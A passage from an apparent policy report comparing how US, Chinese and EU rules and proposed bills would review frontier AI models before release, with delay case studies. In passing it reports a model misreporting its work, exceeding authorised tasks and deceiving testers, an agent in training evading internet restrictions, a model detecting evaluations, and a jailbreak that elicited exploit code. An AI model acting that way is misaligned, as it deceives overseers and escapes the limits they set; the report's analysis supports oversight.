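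Agencies had 60 days to design the framework and finished by the 1 August deadline. The White House then arranged a meeting with industry for 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It has not disclosed the framework's contents, who has seen them or when companies would start to use it (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would probably not be covered.

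According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Because developers decide whether to disclose a review, the public is more likely to hear about those that went well.

### The window for the example model

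The table shows when government access to the example model would begin under the order and the two lengths negotiators considered and dropped. In the last column, the developer first gives the model to trusted partners on 2 August 2027, 30 days before the public launch.

| Length of government access | Start, if the public launch on 1 September is the first release | Start, if trusted partners get the model on 2 August |
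|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as companies wanted | 18 August | 19 July |
| 30 days, as in the order | 2 August | 3 July |
| 90 days, as in an early draft | 3 June | 4 May |

A window that opens on 2 August contains 22 business days, which leaves two days for fixes after the 20 days of testing that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most risks. A window that opens on 3 July gives the developer more time for fixes, but the testers start only 18 days after the company's own staff and may see a less finished model. The 90-day draft would have worked badly with partners, because access would have started four weeks before the main training run ended.

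Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that offered officials one week in late August, or nothing, would still comply with the order. The threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, and the order sets no deadline for the answer. A cautious developer would therefore have to ask well before July, while the model is still changing, and the answer may be out of date by the launch.

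### What officials can do with a bad result

If testers found that the example model could break into a power company's network, they could tell the developer and try to influence which partners get early access. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Before the May draft appeared, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Lennett notes that both the draft and the final text ruled this out.

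Officials can also use other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, export-control restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government is also a large customer. In February the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither measure was a response to a failed test under the June order, whose framework did not exist yet, but companies may consider both when deciding whether to volunteer their next model.

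De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the review process ran informally during its first eight weeks, with no published criteria, timelines or legal basis. She thinks companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. She accepts that review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades, but she objects to leaving it to officials' discretion. She proposes a public threshold for AI models, similar to the limits export rules used to set on, for example, the length of encryption keys. Those limits let a company know whether it needed permission while the government's methods stayed secret.

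The government's best reason for secrecy is that developers would learn from published tests how to pass them, and attackers would learn what defenders worry about. Her comparison is a reply to this, because neither group would learn these things from a compute figure or a general description of the skill in question. Keeping secret when a review is due protects much less than keeping its content secret, and it makes planning harder for a company that wants to cooperate.

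### Who could stop a release under the pending proposals

Several proposals would replace this arrangement with a law. They differ most on who could stop a model, on what grounds, and whether the government or the company would have to go to court.

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a draft bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). They disagreed over who should run the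 tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, relies on an emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). The bill also sets routine duties that increase with the size of the developer, including model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the broader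 Great American AI Act.

This power would apply earlier than any other in the American proposals, except those in bills that would ban some development outright. For the example model, the Secretary could in principle intervene during the main run in March or when staff begin to use the model in June. But "imminent" is a high standard, and evidence to meet it would be hard to find two weeks into training, when the model has not yet shown what it can do. The power would probably matter most after an incident or an alarming audit finding.

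Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need an order from the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators from a Commerce Department register would review each developer periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of that kind. If they found such a risk in the example model and finished on 20 August 2027, the department would hear by 23 August and have nine days to persuade a judge before the launch. But the reviews need not coincide with releases, so a model could launch between two of them.

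The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. That seems to rule out a repeat of June, when an export-law restriction took two of Anthropic's models offline without a judge's order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause, though other developers would benefit too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading companies have recently disclosed caused damage on the scale the draft requires. A judge would have no precedent for what an imminent case looks like, though this doesn't show that the threshold is too high, since the point is to act before such damage occurs.

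The same test result could therefore have very different consequences under the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft. Under the Senate draft, the government blocks the release first, and the model stays off the market while the company sues, unless a court lifts the block. Under Anthropic's draft, the company can launch while the government makes its case, which exposes the public to the model while its risks are still uncertain.

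The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to pre-launch approval. Developers would give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and launch plans before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The review would cover cyberattack and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, MeriTalk reports. For the example model, the 30-day review would have to start by 2 August 2027, or by 3 July if the agency used its extension. Developers can't know in advance whether the agency will extend the review, so a careful one would plan for July.

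The emergency shutdown power in California's recommendations of 18 November is for a model that is already causing trouble, so the independent tests would have to catch problems before release. How strong a safeguard those tests provide depends on what happens to a model that falls short of the state's baseline standards, which the legislation will have to settle.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status in early December 2026 |
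|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | It judges the model unsafe | No published text; talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of damage or deaths above fixed amounts | Private draft |
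| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations, within a time limit | Serious cyber or weapons capabilities | Introduced in the House; with two committees |
| California's recommendations | The state | The developer will not contain a dangerous model | Draft legislation; legislators return on 7 December |

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build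 their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns the Secretary's emergency power.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A binding federal check would therefore need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will be a new member of the House, has proposed independently verified safety standards with fines for companies that violate them.

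The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would intervene later than the FRONTIER Act, letting the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown only after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents.

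### Would a binding check catch faults in time?

The main argument for a binding check is that a developer should not be the only judge of a model that could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Government testers also have knowledge that developers lack, as when an intelligence agency knows which systems foreign attackers are trying to enter and how. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the June order but said the government must be able "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk".

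Opponents can reply that cooperation already gets faults fixed, since OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day without a law requiring it. But a one-day repair doesn't show what a company would do if the repair took two months and a rival was about to launch. Binding tests are meant for such cases. Voluntary testing will seldom reveal them, because a company that expects a test to find a serious delay can decline it.

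A harder objection is that the tests may not be good enough to base a legal decision on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and missed serious mistakes along the way. A dangerous model could pass such a review, and its developer could advertise the pass. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies more strongly here than it did to SB 1047's size threshold.

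Passing a weak test is little evidence that a model is safe, but failing one is still informative. If a model breaks into a simulated power network during a test, better testing methods won't remove that ability. A law could therefore let officials act on a failure without treating a pass as a certificate of safety, and it could require the developer to state in its public report that a pass is not one.

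### Does the government have the people to do it?

A rule that forbids release until an agency has finished its assessment depends on the agency's ability to do the work. CAISI has $10 million a year, no permanent head and, after several departures, fewer experienced staff. Developers could wait for officials who don't have time to examine the model, and the officials might then approve it with little scrutiny to clear the queue.

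The workload itself isn't enormous. If five developers each released four major models a year and every review took 30 days, the centre would do 20 reviews a year, with between one and two under way at any time on average. If every review were extended to 60 days, the average would be a little over three. The present budget would allow up to $500,000 per review if the centre did no other work. Reviewing substantially modified versions would add to the workload, perhaps by a lot, since developers change their models constantly. Britain's larger budget suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than the turnover in leadership, and OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre.

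The American AI Security Act limits how long the agency can review a model, after which the developer can go ahead. That protects companies from a slow agency, but it weakens the check when the agency is busiest, for instance if three leading developers submit models in the same month. A better design might let the agency review the most capable models first and end its review of the others early. The agency would need a quick way to identify the most capable models, and it could use the government's current threshold for covered models.

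### Who would control the testers?

If the government can block releases, a president could hold back a company he dislikes or wave through one he likes, and this is easier the closer the testers are to the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Others told the news agency that closer ties could bring the testing centre more prominence and money. Closer ties could have both effects at once.

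Companies can also influence their evaluators. They can limit the access of the private evaluators they invite, and they can stop working with them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, which would leave in place the soft pressure on auditors that Rif Saurous described to California's state Senate. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role government testing has left if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders.

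These are arguments against a badly designed check, and they apply at least as strongly to the current voluntary one. Its criteria are secret, no results have to be published, and a company that feels unfairly treated has no decision to appeal. A statute could publish the threshold, require written reasons and let the company go to court, as the Senate draft would. It could also let an affected company or a member of Congress ask why the agency did not act, which matters if the agency favours the industry. So opponents of federal power and critics of industry influence have some reason to want the same procedural rules, even though they would disagree about how often officials should say no.

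### What would a review cost in time?

When Trump cancelled the first signing, he said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Sacks warned him that the measure would slow innovation. Companies earn nothing from a model while officials examine it, and developers have already blamed federal review for delays in 2026.

A fixed review period delays a developer less than its length suggests if other work can continue in the meantime. In the example, the staff have the model for 78 days before release, so a 30-day review fits inside that period if the testers work alongside the developer. Even when a review pushes back a launch, the delay need not accumulate. If a company releases a model every four months and each one waits 30 days, every model arrives 30 days late, but they still arrive four months apart. This holds only if the engineers can build the next model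 while the last one is under review and the reviews keep to their limit.

An open-ended review could take much longer. China's procedure sets no fixed deadline for officials to decide, and Apple's filing there seems to have taken more than a year. So the details of a time limit, and of what happens when it expires, deserve more attention in the American debate than the choice between 14, 30 and 90 days.

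### What about foreign developers?

An American check would not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights online. If a downloadable foreign model can already do what officials fear, delaying an American model for a month protects nobody and leads customers to choose the foreign company. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but everyone else could still download them.

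The reply to this objection depends on where the threshold lies. The models that need review can do something dangerous that no available model can do yet, so they have no foreign alternative at launch. If one appears later, officials can raise the threshold. A fixed compute threshold would keep delaying models that were no longer unusual, though yearly updates like those planned in SB 1047 would reduce the problem. A capability threshold such as the NSA's can also keep up with the state of the art, if somebody updates it and tells developers.

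Developers could also release their models abroad first, but the most capable American models would then lose their largest market, so most companies would probably accept a month's review at home. A foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States could face the same review, just as the EU AI Act's duties apply regardless of where a developer is based. The US could not require a review of weights published abroad. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI. Such tools could be used for a shared review before publication.

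## How long models have waited for release

Release delays since 2023 are a better guide to how long a review would hold up a model than the number of days a rule allows, which is where estimates usually start. However, the causes of those delays are often hard to establish.

### Which dates to compare

The length of a wait depends on which dates are used to measure it. The figures below are in calendar days. For China, they run from the day a company announced or first launched a service to the day it opened to the public there or completed its filing. For the EU, they start from the first launch elsewhere, or from the day the company postponed its European launch or withdrew the service. For the American cases of 2026, they run from the day the company restricted access to the day it opened or restored access.

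Press accounts often give imprecise durations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went offline on 12 June 2026. The government lifted its restrictions after 18 days, and users had the model back after 19. When the model returned, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the interruption at two weeks, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) said the restrictions began about three weeks earlier.

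A company may delay a model's release for reasons other than the law. It may lack the chips to serve new users, or it may still be translating the product, negotiating with a local partner or fixing a fault its engineers found. We can attribute a delay to a rule only if we have some reason to think the company would otherwise have launched earlier. An official order is good evidence of this, and so are rival companies all launching on the day a regulator acts. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the company may blame a law it wants to change. Officials have the opposite incentive and may play down their influence.

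### China: 168 days in 2023, and none for some launches in 2025

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but at first opened it only to business customers and invited users. It made the service available to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later.

The Interim Measures can't explain all of that time. Regulators published them on 13 July 2023, 119 days after Baidu's announcement, and they took effect only 16 days before the opening. Baidu already had reasons to wait, since older rules required security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and the April draft showed companies what to expect. The best evidence that officials decided the end date is that several other Chinese developers, including SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, opened their chatbots on the same day. This is unlikely to be chance, because the companies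 had different products and engineering problems. But it doesn't show when each would have opened without the rule, and Baidu may have needed part of the spring to improve its product.

Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States on 28 October 2024 and completed its Chinese filing for iPhones 618 days later, on 8 July 2026. If the digits in the filing number record the application date, officials had the case for the last 387 of those days, and Apple would have spent the first 231 on other things, such as finding a Chinese partner, Alibaba. However, press reports in early June 2025 already described the application as stuck because of the trade dispute between Washington and Beijing, so the procedure may have begun before the date in the number. Those reports also suggest that part of the delay was unrelated to the model's safety.

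By contrast, established Chinese companies have put new models in their public chat services on the day of release. DeepSeek did this with R1 on 20 January 2025, and Baidu did it with Ernie 4.5 on 16 March 2025, exactly two years after it presented Ernie Bot.

| Service | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot | Announced 16 March 2023 | Opened to the public 31 August 2023 | 168 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US launch 28 October 2024 | Chinese filing complete 8 July 2026 | 618 |
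| DeepSeek R1 | Announced 20 January 2025 | Open to the public the same day | 0 |
| Ernie 4.5 | Announced 16 March 2025 | Open to the public the same day | 0 |

Waits have therefore shortened for companies that already run a public service, which fits the rule that lets them reassess their own updates. Officials may not be working faster, though, because a company that understands the procedure can hold its announcement until its service is ready to open. The measured wait is then zero even if officials spent months on the filing. Among newcomers, the only long recent wait was Apple's, and the experience of a foreign phone maker caught in a trade dispute is a poor guide to how long a Chinese start-up would wait.

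### Europe: data protection and competition law

European users have often received AI products later than Americans. The table gives the main reason that the company or a regulator stated.

| Service | Start | End | Days | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | US and UK launch 21 March 2023 | EU launch 13 July 2023 | 114 | Data protection |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Withdrawn 31 March 2023 | Restored 28 April 2023 | 28 | Data protection |
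| Meta AI | EU launch postponed 14 June 2024 | EU launch 20 March 2025 | 279 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US launch 28 October 2024 | EU launch 31 March 2025 | 154 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora | US launch 9 December 2024 | EU launch 28 February 2025 | 81 | None specific |

In June 2023, Google put off that week's planned EU launch of Bard, its first public chatbot. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Google for the EU, said it had not received the company's assessment of the privacy risks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the national data protection authority ordered it to act, and restored access after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

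Meta's case shows that a company's stated reason for a delay may not be the whole reason. The Irish authority asked Meta to put off training its models on European users' public posts. Meta replied that without those posts it could offer only a second-rate assistant, so it would not launch one. Nine months later it launched a more limited assistant with a model not trained on them. The request caused the delay in one sense, but Meta could apparently have launched this version sooner and chose not to.

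Apple said in June 2024 that the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, created too much uncertainty for it to offer its AI features on European iPhones. Europeans with a Mac could use them from October 2024 if they set the language to American English. The Act's duties on Apple covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, which supports Apple's explanation that the law caused the iPhone delay. However, Apple held the features back based on its own judgement of how officials would apply the Act, which didn't forbid the launch. The update that brought the features to European iPhones also added several European languages.

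Sora, a video generator, is harder to classify. The EU's AI Act can't fully explain its delay, because Britain and Switzerland, where EU law doesn't apply, also had to wait.

Developers sometimes withhold a model from a market indefinitely. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from European developers, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. An average of completed waits leaves out models that never arrive, so it understates the burden of regulation.

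No developer or official seems to have publicly attributed a late European launch since August 2025 to the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after those duties began. Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days because of an American order, and Anthropic restored it for users globally in July 2026.

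This silence is some evidence that the rules haven't delayed launches, because Apple and Meta publicly blamed European rules when those rules hindered them. But a comparison of launch dates would miss a delay that a developer applied everywhere. If Google delayed a worldwide launch by two weeks to finish an assessment under the EU Code, Americans would wait too, and there would be no gap between the regions. The Commission also couldn't enforce the duties until August 2026, so earlier launches are little evidence of how companies behave when they expect a fine.

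### Why Fable 5 was offline for 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

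Although the order did not bar Americans, Anthropic closed the models to everyone because the order took effect at once and the company couldn't check its users' nationality. OpenAI could limit its 2023 withdrawal to Italy because a website can estimate where a user is, but location doesn't reveal citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. A company with such controls might have kept serving Americans, so the order caused the interruption abroad, while the interruption for Americans also resulted from the lack of those controls.

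The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic initially understood from conversations that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the model's safeguards. It gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

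The company and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept hardly any new ability from attackers. Anthropic also warned that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying a similar standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Officials could answer that the order did produce a stronger safeguard. Anthropic says that the federal testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own.

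The 18 days under the controls included finding the problem, training and testing the classifier, and negotiating, and nobody has said how long each took. Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, 14 days after the order. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

If the same thing happened to the example model, it would go offline on 4 September 2027, three days after its launch, and the government would lift the controls on 22 September. If the developer had first sent the EU's AI Office an interim Model Report, the complete one would be due that same day, so the dispute could begin and end before European officials had the full test results.

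### Why GPT-5.6 had a 13-day preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

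The preview opened on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government which partners were participating. Sol is the most powerful of the three versions. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a preview at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the norm.

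More meetings followed. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported on launch day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration.

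Accounts differ on who decided the launch date. The source for the 7 July report said the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and DW, citing Axios, also wrote that the White House had cleared the launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be partly right. OpenAI could legally have launched on 26 June, but the government had taken a rival's best model off the market two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI good reason to treat a request as more than advice.

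The 13-day wait is therefore best attributed to an informal government request, since no rule required it and the testing framework under the June executive order did not yet exist. The request may not account for all 13 days, because OpenAI also justified the phased release by its own uncertainty about what the model could do with other tools, and it might have chosen a shorter preview anyway. Altman had told employees he hoped for a wide release a couple of weeks after the preview, so the extra testing seems to have finished roughly on the company's schedule.

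### Delays that companies chose

Companies have also held back models without a public request from any government.

| Model | Start | End | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, with public weights | Postponed 11 July 2025 | Released 5 August 2025 | 25 days | More safety tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved 28 September 2026 | None announced | Open | Failed the company's own standard |
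| Anthropic's next model | Early training due in November 2026 | Early training due in January 2027 | About 42 days | More work on safety and security |

OpenAI announced the postponement of gpt-oss the week before it had planned to publish the model. Altman explained that nobody can take weights back once they are out. The company used part of the summer to test a copy it had deliberately trained to be as harmful as possible, much as an attacker with the weights could do.

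OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" when a task grew difficult. OpenAI had to weigh the usefulness of this persistence against the risk that the model would carry on where it should stop and ask.

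Press reports described the model as paused, shelved or scrapped, which imply very different waits. Accounts of Anthropic's 30 November announcement also differ. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in the model's release, while KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes a delay in training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a later start to the next model's early training. If training starts 42 days late, the release will probably be late too, but the company could make up some of the time by shortening later steps. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, may also extend the delay in January if he is dissatisfied with progress.

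Scripps News reports that Amodei called the six-week delay a proactive step and said no particular risk had prompted it. A company that chooses to delay a model may still be under outside pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days after disclosing that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, when American politicians were already debating new laws. OpenAI's stated reasons concern the model and are specific enough to be credible, but the public can't tell whether it would have made the same choice without that pressure.

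In these few cases, the completed delay that a company chose lasted longer than either of the American government's interventions. This doesn't show that companies are stricter than officials, because the comparison leaves out short delays. Developers rarely announce that they delayed a model by a few days to fix something.

### Release dates that squeeze testing

A fixed launch date can also shorten testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its o3 model, while one tester of GPT-4 had six months. Since then a few evaluators and developers have given dates or rough durations. The figures below show how long before release an outside tester had access.

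| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | About four weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers | "Weeks", with no dates |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | Not stated |

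METR described its o3 evaluation as relatively short and said it had tried only simple scaffolds. Three weeks is shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, in the EU Code, although the Code did not yet exist when METR tested o3.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo judged that better experiments would take a significant amount of time and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and released the model on 5 February. More time might not have solved the problem, since nobody has a reliable way to hide a test from a capable model, but 12 days was too short to develop better experiments.

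GPT-5.6 is a partial counterexample, because its preview gave officials more time while some customers already had the model. There were seven American working days from the preview's opening on 26 June to the announcement late on 7 July, excluding the Independence Day holiday. Some business users had much longer. Axios quotes an X post by the head of one software company, who wrote that he had been testing the model "for months". However, customers who want the product to work do not look for the same faults as a team trying to break it.

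British testers may sometimes get no time to test a model before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports in September that the British institute would not receive the two companies' new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. The institute had, though, tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 6.3% rate, a tester with time for only ten runs would have about a 50% chance of seeing no completed attack.

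The number of days before release is also a crude measure of testing effort. Anthropic says that its own teams and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that it doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6, equivalent to running about 1,040 chips continuously for four weeks. More people and computers can make up for some lost time when tests can run in parallel, but they help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as Apollo's would have.

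System cards seldom include the date an outside tester got access or how much the tested version differed from the released one. California's law requires large developers to report the extent to which outsiders took part, but not the dates. In June Anthropic promised the American government "expanded early access" to important new models, without specifying how many days.

### What the waits say about approval, notice and same-day reports

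The evidence of delay is strongest for pre-launch approval, because Chinese rivals opened their services together in August 2023. The length of the delay is much less certain. The four Chinese figures average 196.5 days, but that average isn't representative of any of them. Regulators wrote the rules during Baidu's wait, and a trade dispute overlapped with Apple's. A new Chinese provider applying today might wait weeks or months.

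Notice should delay a release very little, since a developer can keep working without waiting for a reply. Consistent with this, no one has publicly blamed the rules for a delay since August 2025. This is weaker evidence about the heavier duty to assess the model, because developers do that work before release, and when a model launches worldwide on one date, outsiders can't see whether the assessment added time.

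When developers had no duty to report on time, Google and xAI published reports weeks after releasing their models, which stayed on sale in the meantime. Under state laws that require same-day reports, a developer must either finish the report sooner or launch later, and here too an outsider can't see which it chose. These laws may therefore burden developers in ways that public waits don't show.

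The clearest American delays of 2026 did not come from any of the three kinds of rule. An export order took Fable 5 offline after its release, and a request delayed GPT-5.6 before a framework for such requests existed. A voluntary system can therefore slow a release too, and its unpublished criteria make the delay hard to plan for.

The most serious confounder is capability. The government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model was unusually good at cyberattacks, and developers are also most careful with such models. Comparing reviewed models with others would therefore count delays that developers might have chosen anyway as effects of the review. A better test would compare similar models from the same company before and after a rule took effect, but companies release few comparable models and competition changes quickly.

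Fuller records of dates would help more than additional news reports. If regulators published when they received and decided each complete application, and developers recorded when they planned to launch and when they finished their own testing, researchers could separate time spent waiting for the agency from delays caused by the company's unfinished work. China's registry doesn't show when an application was received or how long the review took, and the US federal testing centre no longer publishes its reports.

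## What the rules require for models used only inside the company

A developer's staff often use a new model before the public can. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this period, and it never covers a model that the company keeps for itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that companies test cars and toys before selling them because those products mainly endanger the customer. A frontier model can cause harm before it has any customers, because employees can misuse it and it can act on the company's own computers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them.

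### Theft, misuse, loss of control and faster AI research

Spies and criminals have good reason to steal a model's weights before release, when nobody outside the company may have anything as capable. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Acharya and Delaney judged that the industry's security was probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers such as foreign states. A later IAPS guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), puts less weight on outside hackers because an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than those of a model on sale. Both can be right, since an internal model may be just as hard to steal but much more valuable to a thief.

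Staff can misuse a model more easily than customers can, because developers often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An employee who wanted to make a weapon would prefer such a version, but researchers also need it to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much Claude Mythos Preview helps people with virology protocols.

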